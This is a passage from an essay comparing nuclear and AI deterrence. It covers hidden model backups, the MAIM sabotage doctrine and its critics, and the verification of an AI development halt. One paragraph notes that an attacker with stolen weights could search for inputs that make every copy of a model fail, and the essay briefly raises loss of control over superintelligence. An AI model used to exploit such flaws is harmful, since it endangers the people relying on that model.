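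The number of sites an attacker must destroy depends on how well the owner has prepared. Ford worried that the loss of a few nuclear plants could halt the whole rebuilding effort. Many data centres might each have everything an AI force needs, and so work as separate production lines, unless they all depended on one login system or control centre. Chip manufacturing is far more concentrated than the chips already in use, and an attacker could exploit this in a long war.

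An AI model's weights are much easier to hide than fissile material such as Schelling's plutonium at the bottom of a well. A terabyte of weights fits on a pocket-sized disk that doesn't emit radiation. Inspectors could never be sure that a government had deleted every copy of a banned model, so Kahn's objection that everyone would suspect hidden weapons applies even more strongly to AI.

Idleness would harm an AI force less than a nuclear one. People who can build warheads eventually retire, while a stored model keeps all its abilities. It would still become less useful as enemies fixed the software flaws it could exploit and rival models improved. New chips might not run its old code, and its staff could forget how to restore it. Civilian companies would help preserve the necessary skills, because their engineers run similar models every day. A nuclear power industry uses far fewer of the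 skills needed to build a warhead. Much of a country's AI capacity would therefore resemble what Ford called Tier Two, a by-product of civilian technology that governments could hardly abolish.

Comparing chips to uranium is useful because both are physical, hard to make and possible to count. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track chips for this reason. But a chip that serves customers can run a military model the same day, whereas uranium for power stations needs further enrichment before anyone can use it in a bomb, which took 18 days in the earlier example. Chips are also a less durable reserve, because a five-year-old chip uses much more power than a new one for the same work, while enriched uranium will still be potent in 50 years.

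### Can hidden backups retaliate?

Suppose a country hides copies of a large model at 20 sites, each with 16 chips, enough to run one copy. If an attacker has a 70% chance of finding and destroying each site, six sites survive on average, and the chance that none survives is less than one in a thousand. If a planner only needs something to survive, this is better than most schemes for rebuilding nuclear weapons.

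A country that had run 6,250 copies in its data centres would have six left, and it is less certain what those six could do. They might be enough to carry out a cyberattack that the country had already prepared, especially if the attack needed skill more than computing power. They could not run a large fleet of drones or quickly design new weapons. Extra backups would add nothing to the response until the country found chips to run them on, and by then the war might be over.

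The attacker must also know about the backups in advance for them to deter it. A country could announce them, but it could hardly prove they existed without revealing their locations or showing an inspector the model. Nuclear powers solved part of this problem by letting rivals see their submarines and missile tests while keeping the submarines' positions secret. An AI owner might demonstrate the model's ability in public and conceal only the number and location of its copies. This would be convincing if the rival believed the hidden sites had working hardware.

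Identical copies can also share a flaw that makes them all fail, which is mostly not true of warheads in different vaults. An attacker that has stolen the weights can spend months testing its own copy to find an input that makes the model fail. The same input may then work on every surviving copy. A country could reduce this risk by hiding several different models, but it would have to train and maintain them all.

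Backups therefore make more sense as a way to restore an AI industry than as a way to punish an attacker. Waltz's objection that factories cannot deter factories also applies to a backup on a disk in a vault, but not to a hidden site that is already running. To deter an attacker this way, a country would have to keep some of its force active all the time, so the force would resemble a few submarines at sea more than a virtual arsenal.

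### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) suggested a very different use of vulnerability. They are concerned about superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They expect that a state with sole control of it could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it with equally bad results for everyone. Other powerful states would therefore sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed. Each state could foresee this, and so might not try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

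The sabotage could begin with covert operations that degrade a training run and end with physical attacks on data centres and power plants. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, want states to agree on an escalation ladder so that a rival would understand each step as a warning. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next.

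A virtual arsenal deters cheating because its owner can rebuild, so its plants have to survive an attack. But MAIM works only if a damaged AI project cannot recover quickly, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Faster regrowth therefore makes an AI force more useful as a virtual arsenal but makes MAIM less effective against it.

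How long attacks delay a project depends heavily on how quickly it recovers. Suppose a project needs 12 months of work, its rival attacks every six months, starting six months in, and work stops after each attack until engineers have repaired the damage. If each attack corrupts the current training run and engineers return to a backup three days old, the project takes about 12.2 months. If each attack destroys equipment that takes three months to replace, the project takes 18 months. If replacement takes six months or longer, the project never finishes.

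This is a problem for an escalation ladder, because a well-prepared project might recover within days from the lower steps, which a government could take without starting a war. An attack on hardware would cause a longer delay but would be much harder for the victim to ignore. Covert sabotage could fall between the two if it spoiled months of training before anyone noticed, since the engineers would have to repeat that work. The victim would then check more carefully, so the same method might not work again.

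Hendrycks and Khoja think projects are vulnerable enough. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. They also say powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years", which would be long enough in the example above if a state could sustain it. But a blockade of new chips does not stop a project from using chips it already has.

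Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts offer mixed support for MAIM, since the strikes of June 2025 added only months to Iran's lead time and the United States and Israel attacked again the next year. A campaign against an AI project might also have to continue indefinitely, against a rival far better able to strike back than Iran was.

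### The RAND commentary and other critics

Mazarr was among the first to object to MAIM. He and two colleagues responded in March 2025 with the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and he summarised their objections in a later essay. He thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks their intelligence about a rival's progress would not be reliable enough to justify a war, since there is no obvious point at which to attack. In his view, each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

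Rehman and colleagues also questioned whether sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope to finish first. This objection is good if the attack would destroy only the new project, but weaker if the attack would also destroy the rest of the country's AI industry.

Suppose a government values its existing industry at 20 and superintelligence at another 100, and has a 10% chance of finishing before its rival attacks. If the attack spares the existing industry, continuing is worth 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 30, compared with 20 for stopping. If the attack destroys everything, continuing is worth only 0.1 × 120, or 12, so stopping is better. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that deterring a determined government requires threatening much more than the banned project. Such a threat is more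 dangerous to carry out, and perhaps harder to believe.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even if it did not stop such a government. The government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also argue that most of the dangers their critics describe, such as poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs, come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are partly right, because a government that feared a rival's project might well attack it without any doctrine. But a public doctrine of preventive attack could also make governments quicker to do so.

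Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reconstructs the case for sabotage as three claims and two conclusions. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that one country could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a huge one. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised almost the opposite difficulty, that a recursion might take only days or weeks and finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years.

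These two answers imply that MAIM can work only within a fairly narrow range. The recursion has to be fast enough to justify an attack but slow enough for a rival to detect it, decide and act. Bas and Coe's model implies a similar range for nuclear programmes. Nobody has good evidence about how fast a recursion would be.

Mazarr thinks superintelligence will probably emerge through many uneven steps, with no single moment when one country gains absolute power over another. He objects that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, when stability came from neither side being able to disarm the other. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, combines promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a broad effort to protect society from AI-related threats. It includes hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating parts of the AI system, so that an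 attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a similar approach for RAND. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They present this as a way to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

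Mazarr's plan faces the same dilemma he found in virtual arsenals, between inspecting a rival's rebuilding capacity and protecting one's own. He wants the United States to learn as much as possible about China's AI programmes while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, both would be harder to attack and to understand. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would "invite panic and uncontrolled escalation". Their fear is reasonable if a hidden project could suddenly produce overwhelming power. But if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a secure reserve is the better protection, because a government could still recover after discovering a rival's gain late.

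### Breakout from an AI halt

The other proposal that resembles nuclear disarmament is an agreement to stop developing more powerful AI. Governments would give up further progress but keep most of their chips, their engineers and their existing models, so any government that cheated would start from a very advanced position. This is much closer to Schell's world of factories and blueprints than to a world in which nobody knows how to build what has been banned.

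Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would last. Some proposals would have countries stop when a model showed a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would need a way to detect violations and a way to stop them. They think the threat of sabotage could stop violations.

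MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that favours a halt, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a monitored site. The draft would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Existing uses of AI could continue.

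The time a cheat would need shows the reason for controlling even small clusters. The table assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100. The target is 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that several American laws and rules have used to identify the largest models.

| Chips the cheat uses | Time to complete the training run |
|---|---|
| 16 | 495 years |
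| 1,000 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 29 days |

A small hidden cluster is therefore no great danger at first, but a government that seized one large monitored site could finish in a month. Monitoring would not prevent this, but it would give other governments early notice, much as the seizure of an international plant would have done under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. They would have to decide within weeks whether to restart their own projects, cut off the site's power or attack it.

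Better methods would shorten these times, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. If researchers halved the necessary computing every year for ten years, the 16-chip cluster could then do the work in about six months. Research restrictions would be harder to check than chip restrictions, because a few people with ordinary computers can test some ideas. Under a nuclear disarmament treaty, by contrast, better bomb designs would still require uranium or plutonium.

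Researchers have proposed several ways to verify where chips are and what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally save a record of the model in their memory, which inspectors could later compare with the owner's account of its training. Hendrycks and Khoja mention devices that confirm a chip's location, and data-centre inspections carried out partly by AI. Using AI might reveal less commercial information to a rival than using human inspectors.

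Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a cheat used 5% of the chips at a monitored site and the records were reliable, a sample of 100 would include at least one of those chips 99.4% of the time. If the cheat used only 0.1%, the same sample would include one less than 10% of the time, but such a small project would also take much longer. Undeclared chips are a greater problem because inspectors would never sample them. Counting chips as they left the factory would be the best protection. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, so this should be easier than finding all the world's uranium, though it would miss chips that owners had hidden before the agreement began.

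Governments could slow breakout by shutting down or destroying chips. A cheat might restart idle chips in days, but would need months or years to replace destroyed ones. Destroying chips would also end useful services and waste a large investment, so countries would be less likely to agree to it. And it would leave less hardware for a country that needed to respond to another's violation. Governments would therefore face the same tradeoff as with a virtual nuclear arsenal, between slowing down cheating and being able to respond quickly to it.

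One advantage of a halt over nuclear abolition is that a country that cheated would not immediately face disarmed rivals, because the others would still have their existing AI models and, presumably, their nuclear weapons. How long these would protect them depends on how quickly a new model could become decisive, which Mazarr and Hendrycks disagree about.

In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Gubrud had warned in 1997 that introducing controls before a confrontation would be much easier than asking for intrusive monitoring during an arms race. He thought countries could verify a promise not to mass-produce weapons, or prepare the facilities for doing so, if they let their treaty partners monitor them. But he expected a weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis,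 when even an ordinary threat of force might lead governments to withdraw.
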